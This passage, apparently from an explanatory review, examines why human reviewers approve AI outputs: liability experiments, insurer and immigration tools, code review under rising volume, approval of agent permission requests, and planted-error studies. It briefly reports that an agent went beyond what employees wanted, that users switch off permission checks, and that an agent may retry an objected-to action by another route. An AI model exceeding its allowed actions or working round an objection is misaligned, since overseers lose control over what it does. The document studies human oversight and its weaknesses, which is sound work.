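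A radiologist who dismisses a flag can also suffer for it even if they missed nothing. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had just had a scan for lung cancer. The cautious advice was to have a further scan immediately, and the relaxed advice was to repeat the first scan in six months. Participants didn't learn who was right, and nobody in the story came to harm.

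| Who advised what | Agreement with the radiologist (out of 6) | Would follow her advice | Would recommend her (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advises waiting | 4.57 | 63% | 7.24 |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 4.55 | 63% | 7.40 |
| Radiologist wants more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 65% | 7.43 |
| Radiologist wants less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 48% | 6.47 |

A radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did lost a good deal of support, even though she gave the same advice as the radiologist who worked without the AI. A radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did was not penalized for disagreeing.

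The AI in that version put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15%, while the radiologist put it at 1% to 2%, so a patient who hears both figures may reasonably want to be sure. Thinking less of the radiologist is harder to defend, because participants had no evidence that the AI was more accurate.

The researchers also asked people whether they generally prefer to do everything possible about their health or only what is necessary. About 40% leaned strongly towards doing more and 19% towards doing less. Those who preferred to do less were unhappier than others with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI, but they didn't significantly favour the one who wanted less. So a radiologist who wants less testing than the AI can't count on support even from patients who prefer to do less.

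Lawsuits and patients both push radiologists towards more testing, but radiologists don't always give in. Those in the MASAI trial didn't call back a larger share of healthy women when they worked with an AI. They didn't face American juries, though, so an American hospital might not get the same result.

### From a mock verdict to a real one

The participants in these experiments read a short account of a case and answered alone, whereas real jurors spend days on one, hear experts from both sides and then argue about it together. A good defence expert might convince a jury that the bleed was almost invisible, or explain how many of the AI's flags are false. The patient's expert would have the easier task of pointing out that the AI had flagged the bleed.

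Deliberation could make the effect of the AI larger or smaller. If twelve jurors were drawn at random from people who share the participants' views of the brain-bleed case, a majority would start out against the radiologist 56% of the time if there was no AI, and 92% of the time if the AI had found the bleed. If early majorities usually prevail, the AI's effect would grow from 17 percentage points among individuals to 36 among juries. But one juror who knows that AI makes mistakes might persuade the others, which would reduce the effect.

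The experiments on chemotherapy also excluded many participants. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 for failing questions about the story, and Tacconelli and colleagues kept only 1,202 of 2,291 Americans. A court can't remove jurors for misunderstanding the evidence. Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they included everyone, which makes the exclusions less of a worry.

A more serious limitation is that every patient in these lawsuits was harmed. The lawsuits leave out doctors who reject bad advice and save the patient, because nobody sues them. The experiments therefore measure how likely jurors are to blame a doctor after a patient is harmed, but to judge her legal risk, a doctor also needs to know how likely that harm is.

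Suppose, using the figures from the brain-bleed case, that jurors would blame 50% of doctors who do harm by following an AI and 73% of those who do harm by rejecting its advice. If a doctor thinks that following the advice would harm 10% of patients like hers, rejecting it is legally safer only if her own plan would harm fewer than about 7%. A doctor who is sure that the AI has made a dangerous mistake will expect a larger difference than that, but one who thinks her own plan is only slightly better has a legal reason to follow advice she believes is worse.

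Most disputes also end before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues argue that mock verdicts are still informative, because lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do. But settlements are often secret, so other doctors learn very little from them. The widower in the Oregon case turned down several offers that would have stopped him from talking about it.

The experiments also do not show that doctors change their decisions out of fear. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. One psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" But *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, found that most doctors say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if it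 conflicted with the AI's. They may mean it, but this is easier to say in a survey than to do when reviewing a scan the AI has flagged.

### The first real claims

So far, there is little case law to check the experiments against. In April 2025, Healthcare Brew's *Are doctors liable when AI makes a mistake?* reported that there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI. British lawyers writing for Mondaq in July 2026 still complained that doctors couldn't know what standard a court would hold them to, because there was no body of case law.

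NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor, according to an opinion article by Sokol published in September 2026 and cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from the same year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received AI-related complaints. HSJ counted eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The regulator dismissed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. These numbers are very small, and they don't distinguish doctors who trusted an AI too much from those who trusted it too little.

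Two American lawsuits concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Both patients had strokes after an injury to an artery that supplies the brain. One of them, Erin Ralph, alleges that the system gave her surgeon the wrong position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The manufacturer's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. Ralph's surgeon may have relied on a faulty system, so her case can't show whether jurors punish doctors for overruling a correct one.

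Organisations that insure or represent doctors are also mostly worried about AI that is wrong. NHS Resolution tells clinicians that they owe patients the usual duty of care when they use AI, and that its schemes cover them for negligence on the usual terms. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argued in June 2026 that doctors shouldn't automatically be liable when somebody else's tool contributes to harm. A representative of The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Caesar (*AI and malpractice risk*, 2026) that the legal system was "ill-equipped to handle the risk AI presents".

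In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It would be unfair to hold doctors liable for faults they couldn't have detected. But a law that protected only doctors who had followed the AI would leave those who reject its advice as exposed to liability as before.

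In the model of the reviewer's choice, such a law lowers the cost of approving a wrong output but doesn't change the cost of challenging a right one. If the cost of a wrong approval fell from 10 to 5, the reviewer's challenge threshold would rise from 40% to 60%. She would also have less reason to check, like the users in De Chiara and colleagues' model who don't pay for the harm. The experiments suggest that doctors are already at greater legal risk when they wrongly reject an AI's advice than when they wrongly accept it, and such a law would widen that gap.

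## Do workload, targets and forms make approval the cheaper choice?

Most reviewers will never face a lawsuit over an AI's output. They have more immediate reasons to approve it, such as the files still waiting and the form they must fill in to object. The best-known examples come from government offices and health insurers, but software companies keep much better records of what their reviewers do.

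### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what its officials should do next in a migrant's case. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year getting documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but don't have to explain why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

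The earlier model of the reviewer's choice assumed that approving involved no paperwork. If it costs her a, challenging becomes the cheaper choice once

p > (D + c − a) / (A + D).

Suppose writing an explanation takes an official 2 units of effort. If only rejections need one, c rises from 1 to 3 and her challenge threshold rises from 40% to 53%. If approvals need one too, the threshold returns to 40%, because only the difference in paperwork affects her choice.

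The difference in work between accepting and rejecting a recommendation may be smaller than it looks on the form. The Home Office says that accepting has no effect until the official also enters the action in a separate casework system. So accepting takes some work too, and it may commit the official to more work on the case.

The rule about changing answers could encourage rejections, although Privacy International thinks it pushes officials towards accepting. An official who can take back a mistaken rejection has less to lose by making one, and if an acceptance soon becomes final, she has a reason to think before she accepts.

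The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that settled the dispute over the documents, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are inappropriate (*Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). The Home Office also said that IPIC follows written rules and was not trained on data. The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, so it did not assess whether officials check the recommendations properly.

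An official can be under pressure even without a target for acceptances. If her manager counts the cases she finishes, she benefits from giving whichever answer is quicker. Privacy International mentions "punishing targets" and backlogs, but gives no figures for them, for how long officials spend on a recommendation, or for how often they reject one. The Home Office checks a random sample every year, but describes this as a check on the data and the rules, so it might not reveal an official who accepts everything.

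A lawyer quoted by Privacy International says officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. They may have had reasons but not recorded them because the form didn't ask. The documents support the claim that rejecting a recommendation takes more paperwork than accepting one, but nobody has shown that this reduces rejections.

Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. In *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, it objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully.

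### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. If they didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal, usually as part of a batch and without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse fifty requests.

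At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals by Cigna's doctors over two months took 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than seventy doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna can't have expected its doctors to read the files, so asking whether they were careless makes little sense.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it covered common, low-cost procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because patients had already received the treatment. The last point is true, but a patient can still be left with the bill.

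The speed is strong evidence that doctors weren't checking individual cases, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the policy doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may not need to read anything to confirm the refusal. But if some patients had a good medical reason for the test, only someone who opened their files could have found it. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

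ProPublica also found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against refusals of one particular test. If a doctor signed 100 wrong refusals and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would receive only five appeals, and the doctor might not hear about them.

### Keeping close to a forecast

Unlike Cigna's doctors, a reviewer may know the patient well and still have a reason to follow the software. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owned naviHealth, which managed care for people leaving hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compared each patient with earlier ones to forecast how many days they would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%.

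Suppose a case manager has 20 patients and the tool forecasts a 20-day stay for each, or 400 days in total. A 1% margin allows her 4 more days. She can still depart from any single forecast, but if one patient needs an extra week, she misses her target unless other patients go home at least 3 days early in total.

Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts of a tool called nH Predict, even when a patient needed more care. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage, and that doctors decide what to cover under Medicare's criteria.

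Both could be partly right. A doctor may sign every refusal while relying on a file prepared by a case manager who has a target to meet. If so, the doctor is free to disagree, but the pressure on the case manager has already affected the file she reads. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let the claims for breach of contract continue. He didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

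The lawsuit also says that more than 90% of refusals are overturned when patients appeal, and that only about 0.2% of patients do. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the first figure is not a reliable measure of the tool's error rate, though people sometimes quote it as one. Out of 100,000 refusals, there would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and we would still know very little about the other 99,800.

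Medicare's rules have become stricter since then. In January 2024, CMS began requiring the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical need on the individual patient, and it has told them that a predicted length of stay alone can't justify ending care. But an insurer could follow these rules and still rate its case managers on how closely they keep to a forecast.

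The same gap exists in the Medicare pilot, WISeR. CMS's rules on review and deadlines don't determine how many minutes the clinician gets for each file or what happens to her if she often disagrees with the software.

### Polish advisers who almost never changed the result

In Poland's employment offices, an algorithm assigned job seekers to a category after an interview, and the category determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that advisers changed the algorithm's result in only 0.58% of cases in 2014. It attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The EDPS's account of managers who discouraged or forbade overrides is consistent with this explanation.

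Even this number needs careful interpretation, because the adviser asked the interview questions and entered the answers, so she could sometimes influence the category without overriding anything. If a job seeker hesitated between two answers, the adviser could record the one that led to more help. Some advisers may also have agreed with the result, and approval rates don't show whether advisers approved because they agreed or because they felt pressure. But where a manager had forbidden overrides, the adviser's opinion made no difference.

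The evidence for each kind of pressure in these offices varies a great deal:

| Pressure | Best evidence | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cigna's batches and the Polish advisers' caseloads | Whether more time would have changed the decisions |
| Time targets | Weak: Cigna's 1.2 seconds is an average, not a known target | Whether anyone set a time limit |
| Unequal paperwork | The Home Office's own documents on IPIC | Whether it reduces rejections |
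| Monitoring people who deviate | Reporting and a lawsuit about nH Predict | How far the forecasts affected coverage, which UnitedHealth disputes |
| No authority to change the result | Polish offices where managers forbade overrides | How many offices did this |
| No feedback on wrong approvals | The small share of patients who appeal | Whether reviewers would check more if they knew |

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that these pressures work together, making it rational to rely on the system when people are short of time, have targets to meet and see it give helpful answers day after day. The argument is plausible, but the paper is an opinion article, and none of the office cases can be used to measure how much each pressure contributes. Software companies do have records from before and after the workload rose, so the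 effect of volume can at least be examined there.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually propose a change to a company's software in a *pull request*. A colleague reviews it and can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. Somebody then merges the change into the main code, and if it causes trouble later, somebody can revert (remove) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

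The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

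The number of pull requests grew so much that percentages show only part of what happened. The table scales the figures to a company that starts with 100 pull requests a month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but their work didn't grow as fast as the code. Nine times as many changes as before were merged without human review. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

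Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Someone who thinks approval is usually right can take this as evidence that much of the human review that disappeared had never caught many serious mistakes, that AI reviewers caught most of the rest, and that people saved their attention for the changes that needed it.

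But a revert only happens if somebody notices a problem and traces it to a change. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand may cause trouble only when somebody tries to change it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find, which would keep reverts low for a while. Like the nursing units that recorded few errors, the company may have had fewer problems or just found fewer of them.

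Two other figures in the study are less reassuring than the revert rate. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew only 1.8 times. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The merge rate also fell from 91% to 85%, though they describe it as essentially flat. The share that didn't merge therefore rose from 9% to 15%, so people rejected or abandoned more of the work, or hadn't yet merged it.

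He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right. The study is good evidence that a heavier workload led to lighter review, but weak evidence about whether this did any harm.

Output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced, and most of the increase came as each developer used AI more, so the volume of code seems to have mattered more than the announcement. The target may still have pushed reviewers to approve, since asking for corrections delays work that counts toward a number their colleague's boss is watching. The study can't establish whether it did, because everyone at the company had the same target.

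The company is probably not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line of code as in early 2024 on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes.

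Comments fell on both AI and human code, which suggests that reviewers were running out of attention. If they were only trusting AI too much, they should have kept commenting on human code as before. However, some of the code counted as human was probably written with AI tools that left no trace, which weakens the comparison. The gap in review rates may also have existed before AI agents were in use. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% before the agents arrived.

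Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite was true of changes written by people alone. The faster, lighter review of outsiders' AI-assisted changes is worrying because outsiders are the contributors most likely to misunderstand a project.

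*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average. It suggests that this may be because the agents' changes were smaller and more focused. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones did, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without looking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to merge after a person first reviewed them. Merge speed therefore isn't a good measure of how carefully people review, at least without knowing how difficult the changes were.

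### Approving an agent's commands

Code review happens once a piece of work is finished, but an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may ask for approval at each step. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

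Users of the same tool rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may look harder at plans because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and the user probably has an opinion about it, whereas a permission request interrupts other work and may contain a long technical command. But plans are probably also wrong more often, since an agent can easily misunderstand what somebody wants, while most commands are routine. Fatigue alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

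Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this problem, because it knew which request was bad. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after at least 50 other requests.

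This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, but it probably makes people look less careful than they are. The testers were working on an invented project, so a disaster would not have harmed them, and their A in the earlier model was close to zero. People whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The drop after 50 requests may also have a second cause. People who click quickly get through more requests, so the later group may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

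Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier let through.

The classifier did less well in an earlier test on real mistakes, missing about nine (17%) of 52 cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The company called auto mode a step backwards for anyone who was carefully checking every action, though judging by its figures, few people do. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

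Many users have avoided even the effort of approving by stopping the agent from asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate doesn't count the actions these users let through without seeing them.

Unusually, the users can reject a command without telling a manager or filling in a form. The files at risk are often their own, so they bear more of the harm from a wrong decision than a clinician who wrongly refuses a patient, but they still approve nearly everything. A long series of mostly safe requests seems to be enough to make people stop reading, even when nobody would blame them for objecting.

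Every objection to an agent's action still delays the user's own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that she wants the task done and also has to supervise the agent. She may have to object again, since the agent can try another way of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these permissions, recommends letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. It also found that practitioners supervise an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in it and how much time they have.

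Reviewers may not be able to read everything. Anthropic says the requests can run to hundreds a day. At ten seconds each, 200 requests would take about 33 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long to understand an unfamiliar command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, saying that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them.

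Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that the office cases don't have. Developers often use people's reactions to judge and train their systems. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, and the developer counts that approval as a success, the next version may produce more plans like it. Reviewers would then find the flaws in those plans even harder to notice. In the Polish employment offices, a careless approval affected one job seeker, but here it could also make the system worse for all its users. Mitchell and colleagues haven't shown that this has happened.

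## How well do reviewers catch errors, and does pressure change it?

Software companies' records show that people review less carefully when they have more to review. But the records don't show how many bad changes people approve, because nobody has a list of the bad ones. Researchers plant errors to measure this, and they can test whether a bonus or a warning leads reviewers to catch more.

### Errors people can see and errors they have to understand

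In one of the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 US residents to check ten tables each online, taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a claim, such as that a company's 2020 emissions in one category were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. But the researchers had written the claims themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes a language model had made with similar tables.

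| What was wrong with the claim | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Participants could catch a mistyped number by comparing the claim with the table. To catch a claim that broke the rules, they had to understand, for example, that a figure counts only if it covers the whole company. Most participants missed this error even though every screen listed the rules. They didn't accept everything they failed to understand, though, since only 21% accepted a correct claim that depended on a similar technical distinction.

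In the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, a reviewer who catches 82% of errors gains from checking once 2.7% of outputs are wrong, but one who catches only 31% doesn't gain until 7.2% are wrong. Reviewers therefore have the least reason to look for the errors that are hardest to see, and a programmer or clinician may be sensible to correct the typos in an AI's output and leave its reasoning unchecked.

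Participants spent about 55 seconds on each claim, whether it was right or wrong, so errors generally didn't make them think longer. In a simple comparison, slower participants were no more accurate than faster ones. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and attitude to AI, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct claims.

Fewer than half of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. In that group, people who disliked AI were more accurate overall because they caught more of the errors, though they also rejected more correct claims.

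### Does the AI cause the mistake?

A reviewer who misses a difficult error might have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers need to know how well people do the task on their own to tell whether the AI caused the mistake.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always right.

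The aid failed to announce six events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students obeyed about four of the six. Although the aid led students into mistakes they would rarely have made without it, it helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

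Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found something similar with an invented medical AI. In the last of their three experiments, 243 people decided whether patients had a disease by judging which colour of cell was more common in images of tissue. The AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells, so 10 of its 60 recommendations were wrong. On those samples, people working alone made mistakes 4% of the time, and people with the AI made them about a third of the time.

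More than 80% of the people who had the AI said afterwards that they had noticed it making errors. Those who noticed estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%, but still followed much of its bad advice.

Professionals do this too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

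| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare bad advice with good advice, so some of the fall comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, but the fall is still very large. After bad advice, the most experienced radiologists read more than twice as large a share of mammograms correctly as the least experienced did, but they still got more than half wrong.

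People may also defer to bad advice whoever gives it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so a teacher who kept the suggested mark was 3 points too harsh or too generous.

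After a harsh suggestion, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds widened the difference to 0.3 points, or 22%. After a generous suggestion, marks were off by nearly 2 points, and the label made no significant difference.

The AI label therefore made one kind of error harder to correct, but most of the problem was unrelated to AI. Even with the right answers in front of them, teachers left roughly half or more of the original error in place when they thought a colleague had made it.

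### An AI that stopped working

A reviewer also needs to notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. It then got 90% of the first ten sounds right, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

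In the last ten cases, the researchers paired the sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half answered first, a form of cognitive forcing, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers expected answering first to help people resist bad advice.

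In the first ten cases, participants got 81% right with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have got 90% right. In the last ten, the AI was always wrong and participants got 58% right. Because they could only choose normal or abnormal, this means they rejected 58% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The group that saw the AI's output first rejected 65%, and the group that answered first rejected 52%.

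With only 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap could be chance. Given how much individual scores varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 2 points against it. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from cognitive forcing unlikely in those last ten cases, but it doesn't prove that cognitive forcing does harm.

The study also recorded some participants' answers before they saw the AI's, which is rare. These initial answers didn't get significantly worse as the AI failed, but the final answers did, so these participants must often have given up a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues found that they lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI, and suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy may have led them to doubt themselves.

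Cognitive forcing has worked better elsewhere. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging defendants, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. Perhaps judging first only protects people who trust their judgement enough to keep it. Someone who finds heart sounds difficult and is repeatedly told that she has misjudged one may reasonably start to believe it.

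For hospitals that want radiologists to read each scan before seeing the AI's flag, the heart-sound experiment gives little reason to assume that reading first would catch more bleeds. Mock jurors were, however, more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan first.

The participants did better than the AI once its accuracy fell to 60% or below, so they were catching some of its errors. But they still did worse than they would have done alone. A company that compares its reviewers only with the AI would consider the review successful and miss that it could get better results without the AI.

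### Explaining the answer

An AI's explanation might help a reviewer find errors by letting her check the reasoning for flaws, but it can also persuade her. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that supports innovations for social problems. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new inventions and services. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners.

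Lane and colleagues analysed 3,002 decisions by evaluators who worked alone, saw the AI's recommendation, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Boussioux says in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that the rationales made people significantly more likely to follow the AI.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the rationale mattered most when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal. Evaluators then let through fewer proposals that a panel of experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the panel would have advanced. In their abstract, Lane and colleagues worry that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

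Nobody knows which of these proposals would have succeeded, so the experts' opinion is a weaker test than a planted error. Still, the result is plausible, and it may have as much to do with responsibility as with persuasion. An evaluator who agrees with the AI can repeat its rationale if an applicant asks why she rejected him, but if she disagrees she has to find a reason herself.

Other experiments, on the effect of explanations, have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite some in which explanations helped people resist bad advice and others in which they increased over-reliance, and the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. An explanation probably helps most when it is easier to check than the answer. If an AI's explanation for refusing a treatment is that the patient never tried physiotherapy, a clinician can look for physiotherapy in the file, whereas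 a general statement that the evidence is weak gives her nothing to look up.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

The EU's AI Act requires awareness of automation bias, and the simplest way to create it is a warning. Vicente and Matute tested one in each of their three experiments. In the first, they told 175 students either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were right, or nothing about its accuracy. In the two later experiments, some people read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After 60 samples, everyone classified 25 more without the AI.

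The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups of equal size.

| Experiment | What people knew about the AI | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% right | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
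| Second | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Second | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, and never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved mistakes in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third while the AI was on, although the two experiments used almost the same procedure. In the third experiment, people who read the warning still made eight times as many mistakes with the AI as people who worked without the AI. A provider who adds a paragraph about automation bias to the manual therefore can't assume that the warning will work.

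In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was "20% wrong" worked better than telling them nothing about its accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted cases, after the people told nothing had begun to follow the AI more. "20% wrong" also seemed to work better as a warning than the equivalent "80% right", but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The right-hand column shows that people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after it was gone. The general warning seems to have reduced this habit more reliably than it helped people while the AI was giving them answers. That could matter to an employer who wants staff to be able to work without the system, or who uses their decisions to train the next one.

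A warning takes almost no effort to give, so even a small and unreliable benefit may justify it. But it doesn't help the reviewer find the error. A reviewer who knows that one recommendation in five is wrong still has to work out which one.

### Students, online workers and professionals

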